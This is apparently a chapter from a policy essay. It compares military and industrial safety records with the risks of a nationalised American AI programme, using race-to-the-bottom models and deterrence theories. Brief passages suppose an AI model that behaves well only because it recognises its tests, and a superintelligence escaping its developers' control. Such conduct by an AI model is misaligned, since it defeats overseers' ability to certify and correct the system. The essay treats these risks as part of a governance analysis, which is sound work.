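In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories on American nuclear weapons. The nuclear forces seemed to favour high-reliability theory, since they had strict discipline and many backups and had never had an accidental nuclear explosion. Sagan reasoned that if Perrow was right, the archives should still contain near-accidents that nobody had planned for. He found a number that were previously unknown.

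Several false alarms happened during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. One night a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a bear climbing a fence, thinking it was an intruder, and set off a sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring made the alarm sound as an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer had to drive towards the planes flashing his headlights to stop them. Three days later, radar operators in New Jersey reported that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Florida. A test tape simulating an attack had been running when a real satellite came over the horizon, and the operators confused the two.

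Sagan also studied the crash of a B-52 bomber near Thule air base in Greenland in January 1968. One crew member died, and the plane's four hydrogen bombs broke up and scattered radioactive debris over the ice. The Air Force constantly kept a bomber over Thule to watch the early-warning radar there. If the radar went silent, the crew could tell headquarters whether the Soviet Union had attacked the base. Sagan pointed out that this backup could have caused a false warning. If the plane had hit the radar station and a bomb had gone off, headquarters would have lost contact with both the radar and the bomber and detected a nuclear explosion, as it would in a real attack.

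Sagan thought the military learned too little from near-accidents. His 1995 conference abstract, *Limits of safety*, blames the "parochial interests" of people in these organisations. An officer has a reason to play down a near-accident, because reporting it may harm his career or his unit's reputation. Sagan also found that some people had not understood what had happened and that others had covered it up. Discipline makes soldiers follow safety procedures, but it can also make them loyal enough to hide a fault from outsiders.

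Sagan's cases show that senior officials trusted the system more than they should have, but they don't establish how likely a disaster was. A defender of the military could argue that the safeguards worked, since somebody stopped the fighters and no war began.

### Goldsboro and the slow repairs

On 24 January 1961 a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. A blast from one would have been 260 times as powerful as the Hiroshima blast, according to the Los Angeles Times' *H-bomb nearly detonated on East Coast in 1961, author writes* (2013).

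In the 1961 Goldsboro accident, a single plane crash defeated several nuclear bomb safeguards that were supposed to be separate. The National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) describes what Sandia, a government weapons laboratory, found when it examined the wreckage. As the plane broke apart, it pulled out safety pins that a person would normally have to remove, and both bombs on board began their firing sequences. One landed almost intact by parachute and didn't explode because its arming switch was still set to "safe". The other fell freely, so an essential battery never started. The impact turned its arming switch to "armed" but also broke the contacts the bomb needed to fire. Arms Control Wonk (2013) reports that a Sandia safety supervisor later concluded that three of the four safety devices on one bomb had failed.

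Less than three years earlier, an officer had assured President Eisenhower that the chance of such an explosion "approaches zero". But in 1959 Sandia's experts acknowledged in writing that forces kept ready for immediate war could not be absolutely safe, and that the military was relying on the odds.

The Air Force kept flying nuclear-armed bombers around the clock for seven more years. In 1966 one collided with a tanker plane over Palomares in Spain, killing seven airmen and contaminating the area with plutonium. The flights ended only after the Thule crash. Officials then set a new standard that the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion across the whole arsenal should be no more than one in a million per year.

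In the mid-1970s Sandia couldn't establish whether some weapons met the standard in a crash or fire. Because no bomb had yet gone off by accident, senior officials decided they could do more studies and improve the arsenal gradually. But even with a nearly 10 per cent chance of an accident each year, there would be about a 5 per cent chance of going thirty years without one, so the record wasn't enough to show that the risk was anywhere near one in a million. Sandia's safety experts were good, and they identified four types of weapon that needed urgent attention, but the state hadn't given them the power to withdraw unsafe weapons. Although the Pentagon accepted Sandia's recommendations in principle in 1979, the same four types were still a concern in 1986.

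### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is a US Army system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. In its automatic mode, it fires unless a soldier stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three airmen. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) reports that these were two of the system's 11 engagements. Hawley, an Army psychologist, had worked on the Patriot since the late 1970s.

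The computer misidentified the Tornado as a radar-homing missile, and the crew trusted the identification. Commanders then put the launchers on standby to allow a second look before anything fired. But this safeguard helped to cause the loss of the F-18. Radar interference made the system report a nonexistent ballistic missile, and an officer ordered the crews to bring their launchers to "ready", meaning only that they should prepare. The system was still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired, and its missile hit the F-18.

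Hawley warned the Army in 1992 that crews would trust the automatic mode too much. The Army, pleased with the Patriot's performance in the 1991 Gulf War, then shortened training and used less experienced crews. After 2003 it added checks before firing and taught crews to question the computer, but Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar mistakes still happened in tests. Allied pilots had also become so afraid of the Patriot that one fired on a battery, according to The National Interest's *Fact*.

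Hawley calls the shootdowns normal accidents in Perrow's sense. The false missile track and the misunderstood order fit that description. But the Army could have trained its crews for longer and acted on the warning, so high-reliability theory explains at least as much.

*Machine Failing* (2024) offers another explanation, that armed forces buy and develop software badly. It cites the Patriot and the 2017 collision of the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* with an oil tanker, which killed ten sailors. The Navy first blamed the crew, but later investigations found problems with the navigation software. One likely cause of such failures, which Hawley describes, is that the Pentagon usually fixes a system's requirements at the start, so soldiers discover the faults when it is too late to change the design easily. An agency that trained its own AI models could put developers and users in the same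 building, which might help.

### Submarines and naval reactors

The best evidence on military operators comes from the US Navy's submarines. On 10 April 1963 the submarine *Thresher* sank during a deep test dive, killing all 129 people aboard. It had about 3,000 brazed pipe joints exposed to sea pressure. At its last overhaul, the shipyard had used a new ultrasonic test on 145 of them, as many as it could check without delaying the ship, and found that 14 per cent of those were below standard. Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan told Congress that a joint had probably burst (*Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, 2003). Spray then caused short circuits that shut down the reactor, and ice probably blocked the air system that should have brought the submarine to the surface.

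Within two months the Navy created SUBSAFE, a programme with the narrow purpose of keeping water out of submarines and getting them back to the surface if it comes in. Workers must sign records for every relevant part, weld and test. The Navy won't certify work without a record, however good the work is. Three separate offices take part in certification. One manages the submarine's cost and schedule, another sets the technical standards, and the third audits the work. Any of them can stop the process until the others resolve its concern.

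The US Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963, or about one every three years. Since then it has lost only the *Scorpion*, in 1968, which had not been certified under the SUBSAFE safety programme. This comparison overstates the improvement a little, because many of the earlier losses involved primitive submarines or happened during the world wars. From 1946 to 1963 the Navy lost three, or about one every six years. At that rate it would have lost six or seven in the next four decades, so the improvement still looks large, though better designs probably explain some of it.

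In the mid-1980s, reviewers found that SUBSAFE staff had become complacent after the programme's success and had begun to treat firm requirements as goals. The Navy set up the independent audit office, one of the features that outsiders now admire, in 1985, more than 20 years after the programme began.

Naval Reactors, a separate organisation founded by Admiral Hyman Rickover in 1948, runs the Navy's nuclear propulsion. Its director is responsible for every reactor from design to disposal, serves for eight years, and holds posts in both the Navy and the Department of Energy. In 2003 it had 103 reactors, as many as the American commercial industry. *Statement of Admiral F. L. “Skip” Bowman*, the director's testimony to Congress, describes how his engineers first worked out which solutions were technically acceptable, and only then considered cost and schedule. Staff who disagreed with a decision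 presented their case to him directly.

American nuclear ships have travelled more than 179 million miles without a reactor accident or a release of radioactivity that harmed people or the environment, according to *Hyman Rickover and the Legacy of Naval Nuclear Propulsion* (Williams, 2026). Williams heads the agency that oversees the programme, so this is an official claim, but a serious accident would have been hard to hide for 70 years.

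Naval Reactors also enforces its own safety rules, which seems to contradict the lesson of the Atomic Energy Commission. Its director may have been able to both run the programme and enforce its rules because other officers decided where the ships went and when. He would have been held responsible for an accident, but got little credit for a faster deployment.

Other state operators did much worse with similar technology. In January 1961 an operator pulled a control rod too far out of a small Army reactor in Idaho, causing a power surge and an explosion that killed all three men on duty. The Soviet navy had several fatal reactor accidents, including one on the submarine K-19 that same year. NASA, a civilian agency, lost the space shuttle *Columbia* and its crew of seven in 2003. Investigators thought NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with the loss as the physical causes, according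 to the House Science Committee's *NASA’s Organizational and Management Challenges in the Wake of the Columbia Disaster* (2003). They held up the Navy's programmes as examples for NASA. The US government ran both good and bad programmes, so state ownership can't explain the difference.

### Deepwater Horizon

Private companies have had disasters of the same kind. On 20 April 2010 an oil well that BP was drilling in the Gulf of Mexico blew out beneath the rig *Deepwater Horizon*. The explosion killed 11 workers, and oil flowed into the sea for 87 days. The well was weeks behind schedule and tens of millions of dollars over budget. A pressure test had shown the cement might not be holding back the oil and gas, but the crew and BP's managers on the rig explained the result away. The blowout preventer, the last safeguard, then failed to seal the well.

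A presidential commission found that many of the decisions that raised the risk had also saved the companies time and money. The crew ignored a warning much as the Army had ignored Hawley's, even though no general had set a deadline. Responsibility was divided among BP, which owned most of the well, Transocean, which owned the rig, and Halliburton, which supplied the cement. Nobody had the authority over the whole operation that Rickover had over his reactors.

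The Deepwater Horizon disaster cost BP more than $60 billion, which gave other oil companies a strong reason to be careful. A military or intelligence agency wouldn't face a bill like that. But the threat of such a loss hadn't made BP careful enough to prevent the spill.

We can't tell from these cases whether states or firms have more accidents, because historians choose the memorable ones and nobody has counted the comparable operations that went well. The pollution records that Konisky and Teodoro studied provide better statistics, and public operators did slightly worse in them, but these records concern routine violations.

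### What a military AI programme could copy

A military AI programme could adopt SUBSAFE's organisation almost unchanged. Congress could give the programme's director a fixed eight-year term and make one person answerable for the models from training to retirement. Safety engineers could report to someone other than the manager responsible for the deadline, and their office could have the power to stop a training run or a release. Staff could record objections in writing, which the director would have to answer. A private company could do the same, though its board could abolish the arrangement more easily than an agency could ignore a statute.

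On aircraft carriers, even a junior sailor may call off a landing but cannot order one. An AI programme could adopt a similar rule, letting any engineer pause a run but requiring several people to restart it. A pause would usually do little harm beyond lost time and money, though it might do more if the model were already defending a network in wartime.

The programme could not copy the knowledge behind the rules. La Porte and Consolini, two of the researchers who developed high-reliability theory, said the organisations they studied had "nearly full knowledge" of their technology. Dulac and colleagues think this is why the theory helps so little with new and uncertain systems. A Navy inspector can test a weld against a known standard, but frontier AI has no settled safety standard and no equivalent test for whether a model has the goals its developers intended. A programme could collect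 thousands of signed test records and still certify a model that had behaved well only because it recognised the tests.

Naval reactors also change slowly. The reactor plant for the new Columbia-class submarines has taken more than two decades to develop, according to *Statement of Admiral William Houston* (Houston, 2026). By contrast, Hegseth's target for adopting a new AI model is 30 days. In 2003 Bowman's senior managers had worked in his programme for more than 25 years on average. Nobody has that much experience with large language models, and the few experts can earn far more at the labs.

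Redundancy would also be harder. If an agency used one copy of a model to supervise another, both copies might have the same fault, and c in the equation above would be large. Separately trained models from different developers would help, though they might still share faults if they had learned from similar data. Military use would spread any remaining fault widely. Small Wars Journal (2025) points out that the 2003 Patriot failure involved one battery's identification system, whereas an error in a shared AI model would appear everywhere the model ran.

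The Navy learned from the loss of the submarine *Thresher* because it could investigate and repair its other submarines. An AI programme could learn from small failures in the same way, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face break-in. It could not count on having that chance after losing control of an AI system, so its safety office would need to use its power to stop work before it had proof of danger.

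## How merging competitors changes the incentive to cut safety

A safety office is more likely to stop work early if stopping doesn't let a competitor win. This is the strongest safety argument for a nationalised programme that absorbs the American labs, since its director would have no domestic rival.

The people who run the labs describe the same problem. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said "I think so" when asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed, but added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement" (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026, *Racing to Ruin*). A merged project needs no such agreement among domestic labs, because one director decides for all of them.

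### The race model

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) presents a simple model of the pressure to cut safety. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c (its skill at building AI) and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winner's own safety level, so the losers' precautions make no difference.

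Each team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is *enmity*, or how much the team minds losing to that rival. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the follower by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by dropping its own safety just below s − D. That gives it a chance of about s − D of a safe success. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s × (1 − e). It therefore gains by undercutting when

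s − D > s × (1 − e)

which simplifies to

s > D ÷ e

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without provoking this, so it chooses s = D/e, or 1 if D/e is more than 1, which is also the result Armstrong and colleagues give. The risk of disaster is then 1 − D/e, which falls as the leader gets further ahead and rises the more the follower minds losing.

The enmity in this formula is the follower's towards the leader. Even a leader with no ill will towards anyone has to cut safety if the follower fears its victory. This matters for nationalisation because a rival state might fear a victory by the Pentagon more than one by Google.

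### An example with a foreign rival

In an invented example, the leading American lab has a domestic rival close behind, with D = 0.1 and e = 0.2. A foreign rival is further behind but more hostile, with D = 0.3 and e = 0.5. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity and mention separate values only as a possible refinement, so the example extends their model slightly. The domestic rival would undercut any safety level above 0.5, and the foreign rival any level above 0.6. The leader has to deter both, so it chooses 0.5.

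| Situation | Domestic limit on s | Foreign limit on s | Disaster risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate American labs | 0.1 ÷ 0.2 = 0.5 | 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6 | 50% |
| Merged labs, nothing else changes | None | 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6 | 40% |
| Merged labs, and pooled computing power raises the foreign lead to 0.4 | None | 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8 | 20% |
| Merged labs, and the rival state responds by catching up and becoming more hostile | None | 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25 | 75% |

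The merger helps in the second row because the domestic rival had limited the leader's safety more than the foreign rival did. If the foreign rival had been only 0.2 behind from the start, it would have held the leader's safety level to 0.4, and merging the American labs would have left the risk at 60 per cent. The merged project is safer than the separate labs were only if the foreign rival's D/e stays above 0.5. Even with the larger lead of 0.4, the benefit disappears once that rival's enmity reaches 0.8.

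Whether pooling would extend the lead partly determines which row is realistic. Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, argue that a huge state project can greatly speed up research only once scientists can divide the remaining problem into parts for many teams to work on at once. They think the United States would probably not have had a bomb by 1935 even if it had spent 40 per cent of its GDP on nuclear physics in 1932.

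Progress in AI now depends heavily on computing power, so pooling the labs' chips would probably speed up a merged project, though perhaps less than one might expect. The economist Gan (2026) assumes in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that quadrupling a lab's research computing only doubles its pace. On that assumption, three equal labs would together move about 1.7 times as fast as one. Bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas could cancel some of that gain, according to Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). Forethought also doubts that the merged project would use its lead to slow down. A government that had merged the labs to beat China might find a pause politically harder, even with more time to spare.

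### Does secrecy make a race safer?

Armstrong and colleagues also found that teams take more risks when they know more about capabilities. In their model, each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, and a larger μ means that skill counts for more compared with risk-taking. Putting μ = 2 and e = 1 into their formulas gives these risks of disaster:

| Number of teams | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
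|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

With these values, fewer teams means less risk, whatever the teams know. In the middle column, fewer teams can mean more risk if skill matters much more, because then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. Information adds to the risk because a leading team that sees a follower just behind will cut its precautions to stay ahead.

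On this one point, a secret programme is safer in the model. But the safest column requires teams that don't know even their own capability, and frontier labs test their models constantly, so a secret programme could at best move a two-team race from the last column to the middle one. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can make it harder for teams to build the trust they need to reach agreements. Secrecy also hides errors from people who might catch them.

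Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, mostly reach the opposite conclusion. In their model, states that learn about each other's capabilities compete less if they find they are far apart, but drastically reduce safety if they find they are close. Public information in the model is on balance less risky than private information, except when the race is highly decisive, meaning that a small lead makes victory much more likely. Armstrong and colleagues model the most decisive kind of race, in which the highest score always wins. So the argument for secrecy should appeal most to people who agree with Aschenbrenner that a few months' lead could decide a war.

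*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a follow-up to *Racing to Ruin* by the same economists, gives another argument against secrecy. It models two firms that can speed up or pause at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible when the more advanced firm's AI gets ahead of safety research. If the danger is low, the firms race. If it is high enough, each prefers to wait for safety research to catch up, provided the other does too. At levels of danger in between, either racing or waiting can last. If each firm can hide new capabilities for a while, cheating becomes more tempting, because a firm can build a bigger lead before the other reacts. A classified programme might hide its capabilities for years.

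Faster information doesn't always help. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops can't start again, and each firm may wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself. If the firms trust each other only moderately, learning sooner that the other has stopped can at first make waiting more attractive.

### Followers who gamble

The follower in the race model never takes the gamble, because the leader gives up enough safety to deter it. Real followers may be harder to deter. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, models states that may deploy a technology before learning how to control its dangers. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the follower is weak, the follower doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up. A capable follower facing a bitter enemy will cut corners to get ahead, and in that case the shared danger falls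 if it catches up.

This complicates the third row of the invented example, in which a bigger American lead brought the risk down to 20 per cent. If China were hostile enough and close enough to have a chance, pulling further ahead might provoke it into deploying something unsafe. A lead so large that China had no chance would remove the temptation, but an American project would first have to pass through the smaller leads that might provoke China.

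*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives this some support. Participants chose between safe and unsafe development, and those who had fallen behind were more likely to choose the unsafe kind. Participants also responded to their opponents' latest moves. People playing a simple game are weak evidence about governments, which have more to lose and more time to think.

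### How much difference the number of labs makes

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that splitting an industry among more firms makes it more dangerous, because each firm shifts resources from safety to speed. If the market is crowded enough, firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. A catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part, so each might as well try to win. The model supports merging labs only in some circumstances.

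Gan puts illustrative numbers on a similar idea. He considers the period between an AI that can do the work of machine-learning engineers and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. A lab accepts another month of delay during this period only if

V ≥ N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

where V is the amount of catastrophe hazard that the month removes, N is the number of labs and r is the monthly discount rate. The commercial prize for leading the market makes up a share π of the industry's value, and κ measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds of winning it. With three labs, the right-hand side comes to 8.3 per cent a month. If N is 1, it falls to 0.25 per cent, because a single owner bears the whole hazard and has nobody to beat.

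| Who sets the pace | Length of the period | Catastrophe probability |
|---|---|---|
| Four or five racing labs | 15 months | 81% |
| Three racing labs | 18 months | 75% |
| Two racing labs | 28 months | 53% |
| One pace for all, at most 12 months slower than the three-lab race | 30 months | 47% |
| One pace for all, no time limit | 69 months | 6% |

The 75 per cent is an assumption Gan takes from an AI Futures Project scenario, not a forecast. When he starts from 25 per cent, a common pace cuts the risk to about 4 per cent. The fourth row is probably the most relevant to a government project. Gan leaves out foreign rivals, but a merged American project with a Chinese lab a year behind could hardly take an extra 51 months. It would need to accept something like the 12-month delay, which achieves well under half of the reduction.

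A developer with no competitor still has reasons to keep advancing a dangerous technology. The monopolist in *Racing to Ruin* does so until the growth in its profits no longer makes up for the added danger. Two competing firms go at least as far. They stop at the same point as the monopolist if a rival's progress doesn't change the percentage by which a firm's own progress raises its profits, and in that case merging them wouldn't change how far they go. A military monopolist would have a similar incentive, since it would expect each improvement to give it more power over an enemy.

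### Binding rules instead of a merger

In Gan's model, a law that set the same pace for every lab would produce the result in his last row without a merger, and the labs would remain privately owned. One lab slowing to that pace alone achieves much less, because the other two slow down only partly, and the risk falls from 75 to 57 per cent. The White House Accord sets no limit on speed, so in Gan's model the labs would race as fast as before, though the accord's audits could still make them safer.

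In the invented example too, a law forbidding American labs to go below a safety level of 0.6 would stop the domestic rival from undercutting, and the risk would fall to 40 per cent, as it does after a merger. Fudenberg and Koh note in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that more than 1,300 computer scientists have signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI.

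Labs could also reduce the enmity between them by owning shares in one another or promising to share very large profits, so that each would mind losing less. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the race model to study such a promise. In the example, cutting the domestic rival's enmity from 0.2 to 0.15 raises its limit to 0.67, and only the foreign rival then matters.

Rules have a practical weakness that a merger avoids. A regulator has to find out how fast each lab is going and how careful it is, and the labs have reasons to mislead her. The director of a merged project can ask her staff and give them orders. But nobody has a reliable way to measure s, so the director might also be wrong about it.

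Governments can also enter the race. A public project that put safety first could encourage private developers to be more cautious, according to a UChicago Harris (2026) article about work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues at the university. This argument supports adding a competitor, and it holds only if the public project is cautious. Hegseth's memorandum makes that doubtful for a Pentagon project under him. Private labs would probably speed up too if they saw a well-funded government rival rushing.

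### Rivalry inside one project

Merging the labs puts them under one director but doesn't necessarily stop them competing. Forethought points out that teams within a single project may race one another for money, computing power or credit. American weapons programmes have often worked this way. In 1952 the government opened a second nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore, partly to give Los Alamos competition. A few years later the Army and the Air Force each developed an intermediate-range missile, and each wanted the Pentagon to choose its own.

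Rival teams on the same side would mind losing to each other less than rival companies do, but they might also be closer together. If two teams were only 0.05 apart and each had an enmity of 0.1, D/e would be 0.5, the same limit that the separate labs faced. A director could prevent this by holding both teams to one safety standard and not rewarding the one that finished first. Hegseth prefers competition between small teams, so a project under him might keep much of the rivalry that the merger was supposed to remove.

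### When competition rewards safety

Precautions slow a lab down, but sometimes they also help it compete, which we have not considered so far. Forethought calls this a "race to the top" and suggests that labs may examine a competitor's systems for faults, publish safety research to look more responsible, or make safer products because customers want them and can tell the difference.

Suppose we change the race model so that customers reward precautions enough to make up for half the speed a lab loses by taking them. A lab's score is then c − s/2. A follower has to cut its safety twice as far to overtake a leader in the same market, so the leader can be twice as safe before the follower gains by trying. In the invented example, the domestic limit rises from 0.5 to 1, so the domestic rival no longer limits the leader's safety.

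Competing labs have sometimes copied each other's safety measures and tested each other's models. After Anthropic introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published comparable frameworks within a year. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of testing each other's models for signs of misalignment. OpenAI's Sam Altman also matched a promise by Anthropic's Dario Amodei to admit independent evaluators. A single national project would have no rival whose safety measures it could copy, and no rival with a motive to expose its mistakes.

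Competition can also lower standards, as Anthropic's abandoned promise to pause suggests. Customers are better at judging some dangers than others. A business notices when an AI agent deletes its files, and may quickly switch suppliers. It can't easily tell whether a model is hiding its goals, and it has little reason to pay more for protection that mostly benefits others. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) says that the market or the fear of costly regulation may make safety profitable, but that fierce competition is likely to distort that incentive. It proposes that the labs work together on safety research while remaining separate companies.

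## How rival states would respond to a government programme

In the race model's hypothetical example, merging the American labs made a disaster more likely if the foreign rival responded by catching up and becoming more hostile. If the president ordered the Pentagon to build AGI, Chinese officials could reasonably take this as a sign of military intent, since the Pentagon's purpose is military and a company's is mainly commercial. Chinese generals would then have a strong argument for funding a crash programme of their own. If the Pentagon moved the work to a few guarded sites, a saboteur would have fewer places to attack. A president who had called the programme vital to the nation's survival would also have to justify any later decision to pause it.

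There is also a good case that a government programme would be less dangerous. A government can sign a treaty, admit inspectors and make every developer in the country comply, which a private lab cannot do. If the programme also had a large lead, it could slow down without rivals overtaking it.

### The German bomb and Joseph Rotblat

In the Manhattan Project, the United States was racing a German programme that had already stalled. German scientists began military work on uranium in 1939, but by mid-1942 the German authorities had decided that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and they kept only a modest reactor project going. The Americans greatly expanded their own programme that same year.

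In November 1944 an American intelligence mission called Alsos captured a German physicist's papers in Strasbourg, which showed that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, but the Army continued its own bomb project. By then it had committed most of the project's roughly $2 billion cost. In March 1945 James Byrnes, a senior official, warned President Roosevelt that Congress would investigate relentlessly if the project failed. The head of an expensive secret AI programme might also worry about being investigated if it failed.

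Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist with the British team at Los Alamos, left at the end of 1944 after learning that the Germans had given up their bomb project. He is the only scientist known to have quit for that reason. Four decades later, he recalled General Groves saying at dinner in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union, then an American ally. Security officers suspected Rotblat of planning to spy for the Soviets, and he had to agree not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving. He thought most of them stayed because they were curious, hoped to save American lives in the war with Japan, or feared for their careers. These motives aren't unique to government work. Tallarita (2026) finds in *Why would anyone build it?* that the bomb scientists' reasons were "eerily similar" to those of today's AI developers.

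The American project also influenced the Soviet one. In 1942 the physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin. The Soviet effort stayed small until August 1945, when Stalin made it a top priority two weeks after Hiroshima. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) argues that the Soviets could not have built their bomb so quickly without American secrets to steal, and that better intelligence about Germany in 1942 could have reduced the need for the American project. But American leaders didn't have that intelligence, and it would have been reckless to assume that Hitler's physicists would fail.

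### The missile gap

After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, American intelligence analysts thought the Soviets could have 500 long-range missiles within about five years. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on this "missile gap". By September 1961 satellite photographs had persuaded the analysts that the Soviets had between 10 and 25 launchers. The real number was probably four, and the United States was ahead. Kennedy's government still went on to build a force of 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

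During the Cold War, the US Air Force, which wanted more missiles, produced some of the highest estimates of how many the Soviet Union had. An agency that ran an AI programme would have a similar motive to overrate China's labs. Companies that want contracts or looser rules have a similar motive too. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes the China researcher Samm Sacks on lobbying in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

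In October 1961 American officials announced that they knew the Soviets were behind in nuclear weapons. The next year Nikita Khrushchev secretly put nuclear missiles in Cuba, and many historians think he did so partly to make up for this weakness. The clear American lead had made the weaker side more willing to take risks. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* cites Kennedy's estimate that the chance of nuclear war during the crisis was "1 in 3 to even".

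### The Manhattan Trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the main reason given for a government project is also a reason against it. People who want the United States to race usually assume, as Aschenbrenner does, that the first state with superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage. The paper accepts this for the sake of argument, and also assumes that states are well informed and care most about survival. On these assumptions, China would see an American project as a threat to its nuclear deterrent, and so to its existence. It might decide that a limited attack on data centres or chip factories was less dangerous than letting the Americans finish. In one war game about an AI race, the trailing sides regularly fought the leader directly.

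China can keep up with the project if its spies can get into it, but security good enough to keep them out would give China more reason to attack.

Katzke and Futerman think the United States could avoid a serious risk of war in only three situations, and none of them helps the case for racing:

- China doesn't understand what superintelligence would mean, in which case it isn't racing and the Americans needn't either.
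- The Americans hide how far they have got, which would be very hard given the size of the data centres and their demand for power.
- China thinks it has a good chance of winning, so the race is close and neither side has time to spare for safety.

They also deny that states are trapped in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by building whatever the other does. They call the situation a *trust dilemma*, in which each state would rather hold back if it expects the other to. Their illustrative payoffs to one state are:

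| | Other state holds back | Other state builds |
|---|---|---|
| This state holds back | 10 | 0 |
| This state builds | 2 | 1 |

(Their own table appears to have the 0 and the 2 the wrong way round, which would make holding back the better choice in every case and contradict their text.)

If p is the chance that the other state holds back, this state should hold back too when

10p > 2p + (1 − p)

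which means p > 1/9, or about 11 per cent. Katzke and Futerman conclude that inspections could be far from perfect and still be good enough.

That conclusion depends heavily on the 2, the value of building superintelligence alone. If we call this value w, the condition becomes

p > 1 ÷ (11 − w)

At w = 9, a state needs to be at least 50 per cent confident that its rival won't build before it holds back itself. Above 10, it should build no matter what its rival does, which makes the situation a prisoner's dilemma again. Katzke and Futerman keep w low because they think the winner would risk war, loss of control and the end of its own democracy. Someone who expects to control the system will set w higher, and the people in charge of a military programme would probably expect to control it. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, also use a formal model to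 argue that self-interest could lead states to a moratorium.

Katzke and Futerman give an example of how a rational state might still race. Suppose American leaders think there is a 10 per cent chance that their own superintelligence would escape control, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if they don't. If they consider a Chinese superintelligence as bad as extinction, they will build. If an inspection system cut the chance of China building one to 5 per cent, they would decide not to build, even if their opinion of China stayed the same.

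### Would states sabotage each other's projects?

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit), Eric Schmidt (former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (founder of the data company Scale AI) argue that the threat of attack could keep the peace. They reason that a state trying to dominate through AI endangers its rivals whether it succeeds or fails. If it loses control of the system, everyone suffers. If it keeps control, it might be able to find every hidden missile submarine or shoot down every missile, leaving its rivals at its mercy. The rivals therefore have good reason to stop the project before it finishes.

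Rival states might start with covert cyberattacks that spoil training runs and, if those failed, bomb the data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting deterrence *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Each state would know that a bid for dominance invites sabotage, so none would make one. Hendrycks and colleagues think this already describes the relationship between the AI powers. To keep it stable, they want governments to agree in advance how a confrontation would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let each other see what happens inside them.

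The theory and *The Manhattan Trap* share most of their premises but differ on whether the leading state backs down when a rival threatens it. If it does, the threat alone slows AI development; otherwise, the rival has to attack or give in.

Barnett and Scher (2025) wrote *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction unless governments intervene. They doubt that the arrangement would last. States would have to be able to see each other's progress and do something about it, so security would need to be strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough to let in foreign spies. Seeing progress and acting on it are both probably easier while training takes many thousands of chips, and that requirement could change. David Abecassis wrote on MIRI's website in April 2025 that the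 proposal needed changes before it would meet the conditions for deterrence.

The nuclear comparison is also misleading about timing. A government that threatens nuclear retaliation waits for an unmistakable attack, whereas a saboteur has to strike first, based on a guess about how close a rival is to something nobody has built. In the late 1950s, many Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles, so it is hard to have much confidence in such guesses. In *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, the columnist Andreas Kluth prefers an image from the nuclear strategist Thomas Schelling, of two enemies with matches in a room full of petrol who don't want a fire but could start one by accident.

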